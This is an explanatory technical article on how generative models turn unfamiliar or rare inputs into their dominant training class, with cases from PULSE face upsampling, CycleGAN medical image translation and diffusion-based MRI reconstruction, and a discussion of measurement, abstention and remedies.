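# Generative models that turn unfamiliar inputs into their most common training class

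## What the failure is and how it can be measured

PULSE is a program that turns a small, blurred picture into a sharp one. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) tested it on pictures of cats and dogs, using an image generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. When the input pictures were 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats.

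Many kinds of generative model, when given an input unlike most of their training data, return a realistic or fluent output of the kind most common in that data. Nothing in the output marks it as wrong. The best-known case is a white face that PULSE made from a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, but similar failures occur in medical imaging, machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots. These failures may or may not have the same cause, and working that out requires some specific terms.

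A conditional generator is a model that produces an output (such as an image, text or sound) from a given input, such as a blurred photo or a question. The dominant class is the one with the most examples in the relevant training data, which for the animal pictures is dogs. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the usual formal definition for image classifiers, which is that the labels of such inputs do not overlap with the training labels. An input is rare if its kind was present in training but scarce. The 125 cats were rare and very blurred, but none was out-of-distribution, since cats made up a fifth of the training set. Projection onto the dominant class means returning a dominant-class output for an input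 that does not belong to that class, as happened with 101 of the cats.

Two more terms come from probability theory. The prior is how probable each kind of output is, according to the model, before the input comes into it. The posterior is how probable each kind is once the input has been taken into account. Jalal and colleagues use a small calculation to show how the two can produce projection. Let dogs have a prior of 0.8, and let the blur be so heavy that even the most cat-like picture is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. For that most cat-like picture,

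P(dog | picture) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

Every other picture puts the figure for dogs higher still. So a program that always returns the likelier animal will return a dog every single time, and an 80% majority in the data becomes a 100% majority in the output. Dogs start with odds of four to one, and a picture would have to favour cats by more than four to one to overturn them. (PULSE itself never computes a posterior. The sum explains why chasing accuracy can make a bias worse, not how PULSE works inside.)

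### Absent, rare or unreadable

If someone feeds a blurred rabbit to the cat-and-dog generator, any cat or dog it produces will be wrong. Weighing cats against dogs more carefully will not help, because the posterior divides all of its probability between the two. The sensible response is abstention, which means declining to give an output, for example by returning "no image found" or "I don't know".

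The training set did contain cats, so a correct answer exists for a cat and the model had some chance to learn it. Declining would withhold that answer, so it seems better to give it with lower confidence.

Some pictures are so degraded that nobody could tell what animal they show. A photo shrunk to a single pixel no longer shows the species, however many cats were in the training set. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, makes the general point that more training data doesn't solve the problem when the input lacks the features that would settle the answer. In such cases, it is useful to offer several answers. Jalal and colleagues do this with posterior sampling, which draws outputs at random, with each kind appearing in proportion to its posterior probability. A user who dislikes the result can run it again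 to see what else fits.

Posterior sampling does not recover lost information, as the single-pixel test shows. It got 102 of the 125 cats and 106 of the 500 dogs wrong. Drawing at random from the prior would get about 100 of each wrong (80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs), so the method was in effect drawing from the prior, as it should when it has no other information. PULSE got 113 cats and 58 dogs wrong on the same pixels.

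In research on abstention, Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to anything in training, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot recover the right answer even though it has seen similar ones. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use the same distinction and count inherently rare inputs as novel, along with inputs from a changed environment. There are good reasons to separate rare inputs from those absent from training. According to Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, classifiers trained on imbalanced data flag inputs from rare classes as out-of-distribution and sort out-of-distribution inputs into the most common classes. If dogs are common in the training data, cats are rare and rabbits are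 absent, a model that declines whatever looks unusual would therefore reject many of the cats and accept some of the rabbits as dogs.

Telling "nothing fits" from "too much fits" is easier. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues do it with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of one. It provisionally assigns each possible label to the new input and calculates what share of all the examples look at least as odd as the new one. If the share is at or below some cutoff, say 5%, it drops the label. An empty set means that no label fits, which should be the result for a rabbit. A set containing both "cat" and "dog" means that the input doesn't contain enough information to choose between them, as with the single pixel. The method has a proven error rate, but the proof assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. A rabbit breaks that assumption, so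 an empty set is useful evidence that no label fits but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why most generators cannot decline

A generator is a function from inputs to outputs, and an image generator's output is always the pixels of some picture. Hendrickx and colleagues write an ordinary predictive model as a function h from an input space X to an output space Y. A model that can abstain needs a larger output space, Y ∪ {∅}, where ∅ means "no prediction". Most image generators cannot abstain because their output space does not include ∅.

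Training does not reward generative models for producing a substitute, such as a blank image, when an input is unfamiliar. The training loss, which training minimizes, typically compares each output with a real example or with the general look of real examples. If those examples are pictures of dogs and cats, a blank image resembles none of them, so its loss is higher than that of a plausible dog picture.

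An option to decline can be added to a trained classifier with Chow's rule, which rejects an input when its highest posterior probability falls below a threshold. This works well for unreadable inputs. In the calculation above, a threshold of 0.7 would catch the most cat-like pictures, where "dog" gets only two-thirds. The rule helps much less with classes absent from training, because neural networks often give a high probability to some known class when the true class is unknown to them. Feng and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which a classifier with C classes gets an additional outlier class, numbered C + 1, and is trained on unrelated images with that label. A second term in the loss rewards the answer "outlier" when it is right. Feng and colleagues found that picking outlier images for their similarity to the common or the rare classes gave better detection than picking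 them at random.

Language models are unusual because they can already, in effect, output ∅ by writing "I don't know", but they often fail to do so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers point out that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no such errors but would fail at the basic goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of real text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that most popular benchmarks mark abstentions as wrong, so a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

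### The class-confusion table

A class-confusion table helps show whether a generator is projecting or making other kinds of errors. It has a row for each true class and a column for each output class, and each cell counts the inputs from the row's class that the generator turned into the column's class.

Two hypothetical generators, A and B, each receive 100 blurred images of dogs, 100 of cats and 100 of foxes. Dogs dominate the training data, and cats and foxes are rare.

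| Input | A: dog | A: cat | A: fox | B: dog | B: cat | B: fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 cats | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 foxes | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All 300 | 220 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both generators are right 180 times out of 300, or 60%. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would call them equally good. But A has one full column: all of its errors are dogs, and it returns 220 dogs where 100 went in. B's errors spread evenly, and its column totals match the number of animals of each kind. A is projecting and B is merely unreliable. (The three birthdays look more like B. A wrong answer that changes on every attempt is a failure to abstain, but it is not projection onto anything.)

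Overall accuracy is even more misleading on the real animal pictures, where it favours the program that produces too many dogs. At eight by eight pixels, PULSE made 111 errors on 625 pictures and posterior sampling made 129, so they were 82% and 79% correct. Returning a dog every time would have scored 80%. The number of dogs each program produced is more informative. The test set held 500 dogs, while PULSE produced 591 and posterior sampling produced 511.

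Breaking accuracy down by class would expose the failure in generator A, which gets every dog right but only 40% of the cats. In other cases, per-class accuracy can miss the failure. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with three equally common classes, where the generator is right exactly half the time on each, but all the errors on the second and third classes land in the first. The first class then makes up half of the outputs but only a third of the inputs. Accuracy doesn't show this skew, because it is 50% both overall and for every class.

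The table can also include classes absent from the training data. A row for 100 rabbits would have no correct column unless the table also had one for "no answer". If 95 of the rabbits come out as dogs, that looks like projection.

A full column shows that the errors go to one class, but showing that they go there because the class was dominant takes another experiment. Blurred rabbits, for example, might simply look more like dogs than like cats. The cleanest test is to change the training mix and see whether the full column moves. When Jalal and colleagues did this with a generator whose training set was 80% cats, PULSE got 123 of 125 dogs wrong and 1 of 500 cats, so the errors had moved from cats to dogs. *PFlow-T* (2026), a paper on generating handwritten digits, has a test that needs no retraining. The generator receives an image with an unusual number of closed loops for its digit,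 such as a 7 with a loop in it. If the output has the same number of loops, the generator is following its input, but if it drifts back to what is typical of the training data, the generator is relying on its prior.

All of this depends on sorting the outputs into classes. With thousands of images, a classifier usually does the sorting, and it makes mistakes. The race classifier that Laszkiewicz and colleagues used for their face images is right about 71% of the time. They kept only test photographs that it labelled correctly, which removes its errors from the rows of the table (the input classes) but not from the columns (the output classes).

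### Why the failure is silent

This failure is more troublesome because projected outputs mostly look fine, and the scores engineers use to monitor image quality do not fall.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues trained the same upsampling methods twice, once on a face dataset balanced across seven racial categories and once on a subset in which more than 80% of the faces were labeled "White", and tested both versions on 1,400 balanced photographs. For a diffusion model called DDRM, the race label of the output differed from that of the original 36% of the time after balanced training and 68% of the time after skewed training. Dataset size may explain part of this gap, since the skewed dataset was about a quarter as large. Yet NIQE, a standard quality score computed from the output alone, was slightly better for the skewed version (6.38, against 6.78 for the balanced one, where lower is better). Scores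 that compare the output with the original photograph did get worse, but people who use an upsampler don't normally have the original to compare with.

Experts may not notice either. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, planted false structures in reconstructed brain scans. Inside the altered patches, the overlap between tissue regions in the reconstruction and those in the true scan fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. FID, a measure of how far a set of images departs from real ones, rose only from 0.32 to between 0.36 and 0.43. Two experts shown a mix of altered and unaltered reconstructions told them apart 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The errors were designed to look plausible and the panel was very small, so the experiment shows that wrong content can pass inspection, but not how often it does. Comparing an image with the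 true one does not always reveal the problem either. On brain scans and photographs of industrial parts, Kim and colleagues found that three common scores (PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS) rated sharp images with false content above slightly blurred images that were correct.

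## Image translation: zebra stripes on a rider and tumours in brain scans

Kim and colleagues deliberately added the false structures to their brain scans, but image translation programs can produce similar errors on their own. These programs turn a picture of one kind into a matching picture of another kind, such as a summer landscape into the same landscape in winter, or one type of MRI scan into another. The simplest way to train them is with pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Many tasks have no such pairs. For example, nobody can photograph the same animal as both a horse and a zebra.

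*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a program that needs only two separate collections of pictures. One pair of collections contained 939 photographs of wild horses and 1,177 of zebras, taken from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

### How CycleGAN works

CycleGAN trains four neural networks together. The generator G turns a horse picture x into a zebra picture G(x), and the generator F turns a zebra picture y into a horse picture F(y). Two discriminators, D_Y for zebra pictures and D_X for horse pictures, score how real a picture looks, from 0 (fake) to 1 (real).

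The adversarial loss connects each generator to a discriminator. For G and D_Y it is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))],

where E_y is an average over the real zebra photographs and E_x an average over the horse photographs. Training adjusts D_Y to make this sum large, which happens when real zebras score near 1 and translated horses near 0. It adjusts G to make the sum small, which happens when translated horses score as real. F and D_X have the same loss with the roles reversed. This is a form of distribution matching, which means training a generator until nothing distinguishes its outputs, taken together, from a set of target examples.

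The words "taken together" matter, because the adversarial loss never compares G(x) with x. A generator that replaced each horse with some unrelated zebra in a different field could score perfectly. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. A horse that goes to zebra and back should come out as the horse it was. The full objective adds everything up, with a weight λ that Zhu and colleagues set to 10:

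L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc(G, F).

Both losses are necessary. When Zhu and colleagues trained on street scenes with only the adversarial loss, the network produced the same label map for every photograph. With only the cycle loss, the outputs didn't look like the target pictures.

The two losses together still allow many wrong translations. CycleGAN often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, and when it turned street photographs into label maps, it sometimes swapped "tree" and "building". A consistent swap satisfies both losses because the outputs look real and swapping back restores the original.

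In its best-known failure, the program put zebra stripes on the rider as well as the horse in a photograph of a man on horseback. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which came from the ImageNet categories "wild horse" and "zebra" and showed no one riding, so the rider was out-of-distribution. Without pictures of riders, rules like "put stripes on the horse" and "put stripes on the large thing in the middle of the field" may have had much the same loss in training.

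The picture is weak evidence of projection because it is a single example, with no count of how often the failure occurs, and a striped man doesn't belong to any class in the zebra collection. The failure is also obvious, since people don't have stripes. The same kind of mistake is much harder to spot in a brain scan.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) varied the training mix to see whether the errors changed with it, a test that the rider picture lacks. They trained networks to turn Flair MRI scans into T1 scans, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They used BRATS2013, a set of synthetic brain scans with each slice in both types. They took 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing, of which 53% had tumours. From the other 1,400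 they built 11 training sets, in which the share of T1 slices with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained a model on each set with each of three losses, for a total of 33 models.

The three losses differ in how tightly they tie an output to its input:

- CycleGAN used unpaired scans. Half of its Flair slices had tumours in every run, and only the T1 share changed.
- A conditional GAN (CondGAN) has a discriminator that receives the source scan along with the translation. This requires pairs, so the Flair and T1 sides always had the same share of tumours.
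- The L1 model has no discriminator. It also trains on pairs, and simply minimizes the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output f(a) and the true T1 scan b, or E[‖f(a) − b‖₁].

A small neural network then classified each translated slice as healthy or tumorous, in place of a doctor. It was right 80% of the time on the test set.

CycleGAN's translations varied the most with the share of tumours in the T1 collection. As that share rose, the classifier found more tumours in the translations. When the collection had no tumours, CycleGAN removed them from the scans of patients who had them, and when every slice had one, it added them to healthy brains. The classifier's results were steadier for the conditional GAN, but its pixel error still varied with the tumour share, and in the sample images the tumours grew as the share rose. The L1 model was the most consistent and did badly only when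 it was trained without tumours and then given scans that had them. After training only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because a slice with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

At 0% tumours, CycleGAN and the L1 model failed for different reasons. The L1 model's training data contained no tumours, so a tumour was an out-of-distribution input. CycleGAN's training data included hundreds of Flair slices with tumours, half of the Flair total, but no T1 slices with tumours. Its discriminator would therefore have classified an accurate translation as fake. More Flair scans of tumours would not have helped.

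The classifier is too weak for its percentages to be read as counts of tumours added or removed. If its errors fall evenly on both classes, it would label 20% of tumour-free images as having tumours. But a constant error rate can't produce a trend across 11 models, and for CycleGAN the trend is large and visible in the images. The classifier also misses partial changes. Cohen and colleagues show slices that it labelled correctly for all 33 models, although the tumour visibly shrinks at low tumour shares and grows at high ones. A class-confusion table built from its labels would count those slices as successes.

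The synthetic data are a bigger limitation, as is the single training run for each setting. Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, used CycleGAN on real scans of vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on a nerve of the inner ear. The translated tumours had weaker contrast than real ones, and their appearance changed when the researchers retrained the program with identical settings. So CycleGAN does alter real tumours, but any one of the 33 models might have come out differently if retrained. Cohen and colleagues call their opening demonstration a "caricature". They advised doctors not to interpret translated scans directly, but did not object to using such scans as extra training data for other models.

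### Why distribution matching forces errors

Simple arithmetic explains the CycleGAN result. Suppose a share s of the source images show a tumour and a share t of the target images do. If the generator matches the target distribution exactly, a share t of its outputs must show a tumour. Let a be the share of all images that lose a tumour in translation, and b the share that gain one. Then

t = s − a + b, and so a − b = s − t.

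The share of images that change class is a + b. Since neither a nor b can be negative,

a + b ≥ |a − b| = |s − t|.

In the most extreme of the CycleGAN runs, half of the source images showed tumours and none of the target images did (s = 50%, t = 0%). To match the target images, the generator has to remove the tumour from every image that has one, so a = 50% and b = 0. A generator that preserved the tumours would translate the images more accurately but have a worse adversarial loss.

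The bound is only a minimum. If s and t are both 50%, it is zero, but a generator that removed the tumour from every patient's scan and added one to every healthy person's scan would match the target distribution just as well as one that kept every class the same. Balancing the collections therefore removes the pressure to change classes but does not guarantee that the generator will preserve them.

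*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves the same bound for a related technique, which adapts a classifier to a new collection of images by making its internal representations of the old and new collections match. If the old collection is half dogs and half cats and the new one is a quarter dogs, then once the representations match, a classifier that is perfect on the old collection can be at most 75% accurate on the new one. The problem is similar with more than two classes. *Batch weight for domain adaptation with mass shift* (Bińkowski, Hjelm and Courville, 2019) gives the example of translating handwritten digits, about 10% of which are ones, into photographs of house numbers, about 20% of which are ones. For an exact match, about a tenth of the handwritten digits must change from other digits into ones. If the discriminator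 detects the shortage of ones, its feedback pushes the generator to make these changes until the shortage is gone.

This cause differs from the one in the cat-and-dog calculation, where a program that always chose the likelier animal turned an 80% majority of dogs into 100%. Distribution matching should reproduce the target's proportions, so if 80% of the target scans are healthy, 80% of the outputs should be too. It also doesn't need a blurred or ambiguous input. A sharper picture of a cat is easier to recognize as a cat, but a sharper Flair scan doesn't stop the model from removing a tumour if keeping it would give the outputs a higher share of tumours than the target scans have.

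Real training only approximates an exact match, so the bound describes a pressure on the generator and can't predict how many tumours a given network will remove. To reduce that pressure, Bińkowski and colleagues train an extra network that weights each example, so that the discriminator compares collections with evened-out class shares. Weighting only the generated pictures was often unstable, with all the weight going to a single example, but weighting both real and generated pictures worked better. Wu and colleagues instead relax the matching condition so that the two distributions may differ by up to a chosen factor. For their cats and dogs, a factor of 1.5 is enough to make a perfect classifier possible, though training may still settle on a wrong one. Both remedies are limited by the difficulty of getting the proportions right without knowing what the test scans contain, a problem that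 Sallé and colleagues describe as still open.

### How the missing detail can survive unseen

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) shows how a generator can get around the cycle-consistency loss, which should otherwise prevent these errors. If a tumour is missing from the T1 scan, for example, the second generator should have nothing to rebuild it from, and the loss should be high. Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet when the second generator turned the map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in the right places.

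The map held the information in a pattern too faint to see. Chu and colleagues boosted the local contrast, which revealed fine variation in areas that had looked blank. When they added random noise to the map of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to notice, the reconstructed photograph changed almost as much as any amount of noise could change it. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, did little harm. The second generator therefore got most of its information from the map's fine detail, and hardly any from the visible roads and buildings.

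The same map can match many photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, so a plain map doesn't contain enough information to restore the original. The cycle loss penalises differences between the restored photograph and the original, while the adversarial loss penalises output that doesn't look like a map. The first generator can keep both losses low by encoding the missing details in a faint pattern on the map. Chu and colleagues found that by adding a small signal to almost any map, they could make the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice.

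A generator could hide a tumour in the same way. The T1 scan would look healthy but contain a faint pattern from which the return generator could restore the tumour in the Flair scan. Cohen and colleagues cite the map experiment for this reason, although neither group looked for hidden tumours in scans. If this happens, the cycle loss would be low for the images that had lost their tumours, and a round-trip check on a finished translation would also fail to detect the loss.

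### Do newer models still erase lesions?

Many medical systems built since the CycleGAN experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Researchers have measured how these models change lesions and found the same problem in a milder form.

Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025), in *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, compared several diffusion models and GANs at producing FLAIR scans from two other types of MRI. They looked at white-matter lesions, small bright spots that are a marker for several neurological diseases. Experts had marked the lesions by hand for 52 people. An automatic program then searched each synthetic scan for lesions, and its overlap with the experts' marks was scored out of 100. The researchers' own model, YODA, can run as a full diffusion model or as a single-step regression model,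 which predicts the average of the plausible images. Some of the results are below. SSIM, which measures similarity to the real scan, was measured on a separate group of 600 people.

| Source of the FLAIR scan | SSIM (%) | Lesion overlap | Lesion contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scan | 100 | 59.4 | 3.50 |
| YODA, regression | 97.3 | 58.7 | 3.54 |
| YODA, diffusion | 96.1 | 56.1 | 3.18 |
| SynDiff (diffusion with a GAN loss) | 96.2 | 55.7 | 3.27 |
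| Ea-GAN | 95.8 | 42.9 | 2.54 |
| ALDM (diffusion on compressed images) | 87.9 | 32.4 | 1.32 |

The better models preserve most of the lesions. SynDiff invented some white-matter lesions, while ALDM lost small ones, which Rassmann and colleagues attribute to compression. Compression would be a third cause of error, besides unfamiliar inputs and mismatched proportions. Ea-GAN scores almost as well as SynDiff on similarity but much worse on lesions.

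The regression model did best, much as the L1 model had in 2018. When Rassmann and colleagues averaged ten diffusion outputs for the same patient, the result was almost identical to the regression image, so the extra detail in each output was mostly noise that changed from run to run. In a smaller test that turned pelvic MRI into CT, with only four test patients, diffusion produced false organ shapes and textures that faded when the researchers averaged several outputs. Regression blurred the organs instead, so a reader could at least see that detail was missing.

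*Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match to the 0% condition. It studies reconstruction, in which a scanner takes fewer measurements than a full image needs and a generative model fills in the rest. The researchers trained models only on brain slices without tumours, then gave them simulated fast scans of real tumours, with a quarter of the usual measurements. Eight reconstruction methods kept 89% to 93% of the tumours' contrast, although by the logic of distribution matching the tumours should have disappeared. With eight times as much measurement noise, the four methods tested kept 72% to 84%. On CT scans with artificial lesions, two methods kept only 61% to 62%.

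The tumours fade because the model combines the scanner's measurements with a prior learned from healthy images. In a simplified version with a single measured quantity, the reconstruction keeps a fraction r/(1 + r) of any departure from normal, where r is the natural variance among healthy images divided by the variance of the measurement noise. That fraction is 90% when r is 9 and half when r is 1. The calculation is the same as in the cat-and-dog example, except that the prior has more influence when the evidence is weaker. The model does not have to produce a set proportion of healthy images, and a clear enough measurement preserves the tumour even if the training data contained none.

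Tricard and colleagues also tested a remedy called anchoring, which fixes the parts of the image that the scanner measured reliably and lets the model generate only the rest. At a rate of one false alarm per four slices, an automatic test found 47.5% of tumours with anchoring, up from 38.8% without it. For the smallest tumours, 11 to 23 mm across, the share rose from 6.9% to 10.1%. Fading explains only part of these misses. The test compares each scan with an estimate of how the same brain would look without a tumour, and that estimate is often poor. When the researchers built the comparison image using the true scan and the known tumour outlines, the test found 67.4% of tumours without anchoring and 82.2% with it. Anchoring lowered average SSIM from 0.950 to 0.804 because it leaves measurement noise in the picture, so anyone judging by similarity alone would have rejected it.

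Restored brain scans can lose lesions for reasons other than a learned prior. Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, simulated the thick slices that hospitals often use and had three methods restore the fine detail. The scans came from 29 people with 2,597 lesions between them. The best method, a learned one that doesn't use diffusion, lost 24% of the detectable lesions with 3 mm slices and 38% with 5 mm slices. There were few invented lesions. The control, plain interpolation between slices, erased more small lesions than the learned methods did. Interpolation has no training data, so projection onto healthy tissue can't explain its losses. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the thick slices themselves, and the learned methods recovered part of it.

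Networks can also discard lesions that the scanner did register. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers added small details, including abnormalities marked by clinicians, to MRI images and simulated fast scans of the altered images. The network treated the details' signal as noise, so its reconstruction looked almost as if they had never been there. The paper shows this in a few visual examples, and the researchers were unsure whether the altered images were realistic.

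None of these newer studies varied the share of diseased scans in the training data as Cohen and colleagues did, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining loss comes from the dominance of healthy tissue in that data. The usual scores also make this loss hard to track. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on translating eye scans into images of blood vessels, points out that a common score for vessels combines false and missing vessels into a single number. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres would change PSNR, a standard measure of image accuracy, by about 0.03 decibels. They reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an accuracy score and a human reader's assessment on the same data. About one in nine studies of generative methods involved human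 readers.

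## Face upsampling: the white face made from a photograph of Barack Obama

A portrait of 16 by 16 pixels has lost almost all of its detail, whereas a brain scan with thick slices still shows most of the brain. To enlarge the portrait to 1,024 by 1,024, a program must produce 4,096 pixels for every one it receives. A vast number of different faces would shrink to the same 256 pixels.

Upsampling programs usually learn by minimizing the pixel-by-pixel difference between their output and the true photograph. Like the regression models for brain scans, they therefore predict an average of everything that fits the input, and an average of many faces is blurry. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) is instead designed to return one sharp face that fits the input, even if it isn't the face in the true photograph.

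### How PULSE finds a face

PULSE has no training of its own. It uses StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 random numbers, z, into a picture G(z). A slight change to z changes the face slightly, so a program can move from face to face in small steps. PULSE looks for a z that satisfies

‖DS(G(z)) − I_LR‖ₚᵖ ≤ ε,

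where I_LR is the small input picture, DS shrinks a large picture to the same size, and the bars measure the difference between the two small pictures. Menon and colleagues call the left side the downscaling loss, and they set ε to 0.001.

The search starts from a random z. PULSE generates the face, shrinks it, compares it with the input, and changes z slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. If the loss is still above ε at the end, PULSE should return "no image found".

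Many pictures that aren't faces would also shrink to the low-resolution input, and StyleGAN only draws convincing faces from random lists of numbers like those it received in training. Nearly all such lists lie at a distance of about √512 (roughly 22.6) from zero, so PULSE searches only on a sphere of that radius. StyleGAN processes the list, called z, and feeds 18 copies of the result into its layers. Searching over z alone gave poor matches, so Menon and colleagues let the copies differ, with a penalty for differing too much.

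The resulting faces look real. Forty people rated them 3.60 out of 5 on average, against 3.74 for real photographs. On NIQE, a quality score that needs no original for comparison, PULSE's faces scored 2.47 and the celebrity photographs 3.90, where lower is better. Different starting points also give different faces. Duke Today (2020), the university's news service, presented this as a feature because a single blurred image could yield any number of lifelike possibilities.

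### The picture and the dispute over its cause

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 165* dates the incident to 20 June 2020. A Twitter user called Chicken3gg put a shrunken photograph of Barack Obama through a tool that, according to Vice, was Face Depixelizer, an online version of PULSE. It produced a man with white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning engineer, then ran the code on photographs of himself and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and both came out looking white. *Image Resolution in Black and White* adds the senator Kamala Harris and the actress Lucy Liu to these examples, and notes that PULSE turned some women into men.

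Researchers disagreed about the cause. PULSE's creators wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", though other factors might also contribute. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also pointed to the data. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search method. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), he used the same StyleGAN model and pixelated photo of Obama but started the search from different random points. This produced more varied faces, including more that weren't white.

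Menon and colleagues raise another possibility, mode collapse, in which a generator's output is less varied than its training data. A generator like StyleGAN learns by fooling a discriminator, and it can do this while leaving out some kinds of picture altogether. In *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023) found a clear case in BigGAN-deep, a generator of everyday objects. It drew practically the same image for every "space bar" and every "typewriter keyboard", while the related model BigGAN drew varied images for the same two classes. Checking whether this happened to StyleGAN's Black faces would require comparing their share of the output with their share of FFHQ, but Menon and colleagues give only their share of the output.

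Other critics thought the argument about data overlooked the main problem. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, called it negligent not to have tested whether PULSE turned faces white, and Timnit Gebru, an expert on algorithmic bias, objected to reducing the harm to dataset bias. Their complaint is compatible with any of the technical explanations, and the team's testing supports it. Menon told The Register (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020) that the team had tested PULSE on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that is about 90% white. A program that turned every non-white face white could still do well on such a test. Menon, who is Indian, said that PULSE often made him white too.

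### What the tests showed

Menon and colleagues added two tests of their own to the paper. They tried spheres of other sizes, because the restriction to one sphere might have excluded people of colour if StyleGAN had placed them in unusual regions of its 512-number space. They also tried many random starts, which should have found some of the right faces if these were on the sphere but hard to reach. Neither change seemed to have an effect. This contradicts Klingemann, but the paper gives no numbers for either test, and his evidence is a handful of faces from one photograph.

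PULSE's developers concluded that the bias came mainly from StyleGAN. They cited an earlier analysis of StyleGAN's output, in which 72.6% of the faces were judged White, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

The cat and dog experiment by Jalal and colleagues separates the effects of data and search more cleanly, because they ran PULSE and posterior sampling on the same generators. It shows that LeCun and Klingemann had each identified a real cause of the lopsided errors. On the 8-by-8 pictures where PULSE turned most of the cats into dogs, posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong, so changing only the search made the errors far less lopsided. When they kept PULSE but trained the generator on equal numbers of cats and dogs, PULSE got 160 of 500 cats and 179 of 500 dogs wrong, so changing only the data also evened out the errors.

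Balanced training data did not fully remove PULSE's bias. When the input was a single pixel, PULSE with the balanced generator got 319 cats and 183 dogs wrong, so it still produced dogs too often. An unbiased search with no information about the animal should have made about 250 errors on each.

### Why declining did not catch the wrong faces

Because of a bug, the first public code returned the last face it had reached when its search failed, instead of "no image found". The white face may therefore not have matched the pixels in Obama's photograph.

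To see whether failed searches explained the bias, Menon and colleagues ran PULSE on 100 faces from each racial group in FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race, with five attempts per face. The search found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of White faces and 90.2% of Latino/Hispanic faces. East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern faces were all at about 87%. White faces had the second-lowest success rate, when they should have had the highest if failed searches were the main problem. With so few faces per group, the gap between Black and White faces could also be due to chance.

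The bigger weakness is that a white face made from a Black person's photograph counts as a success as long as it matches the low-resolution input when scaled down.

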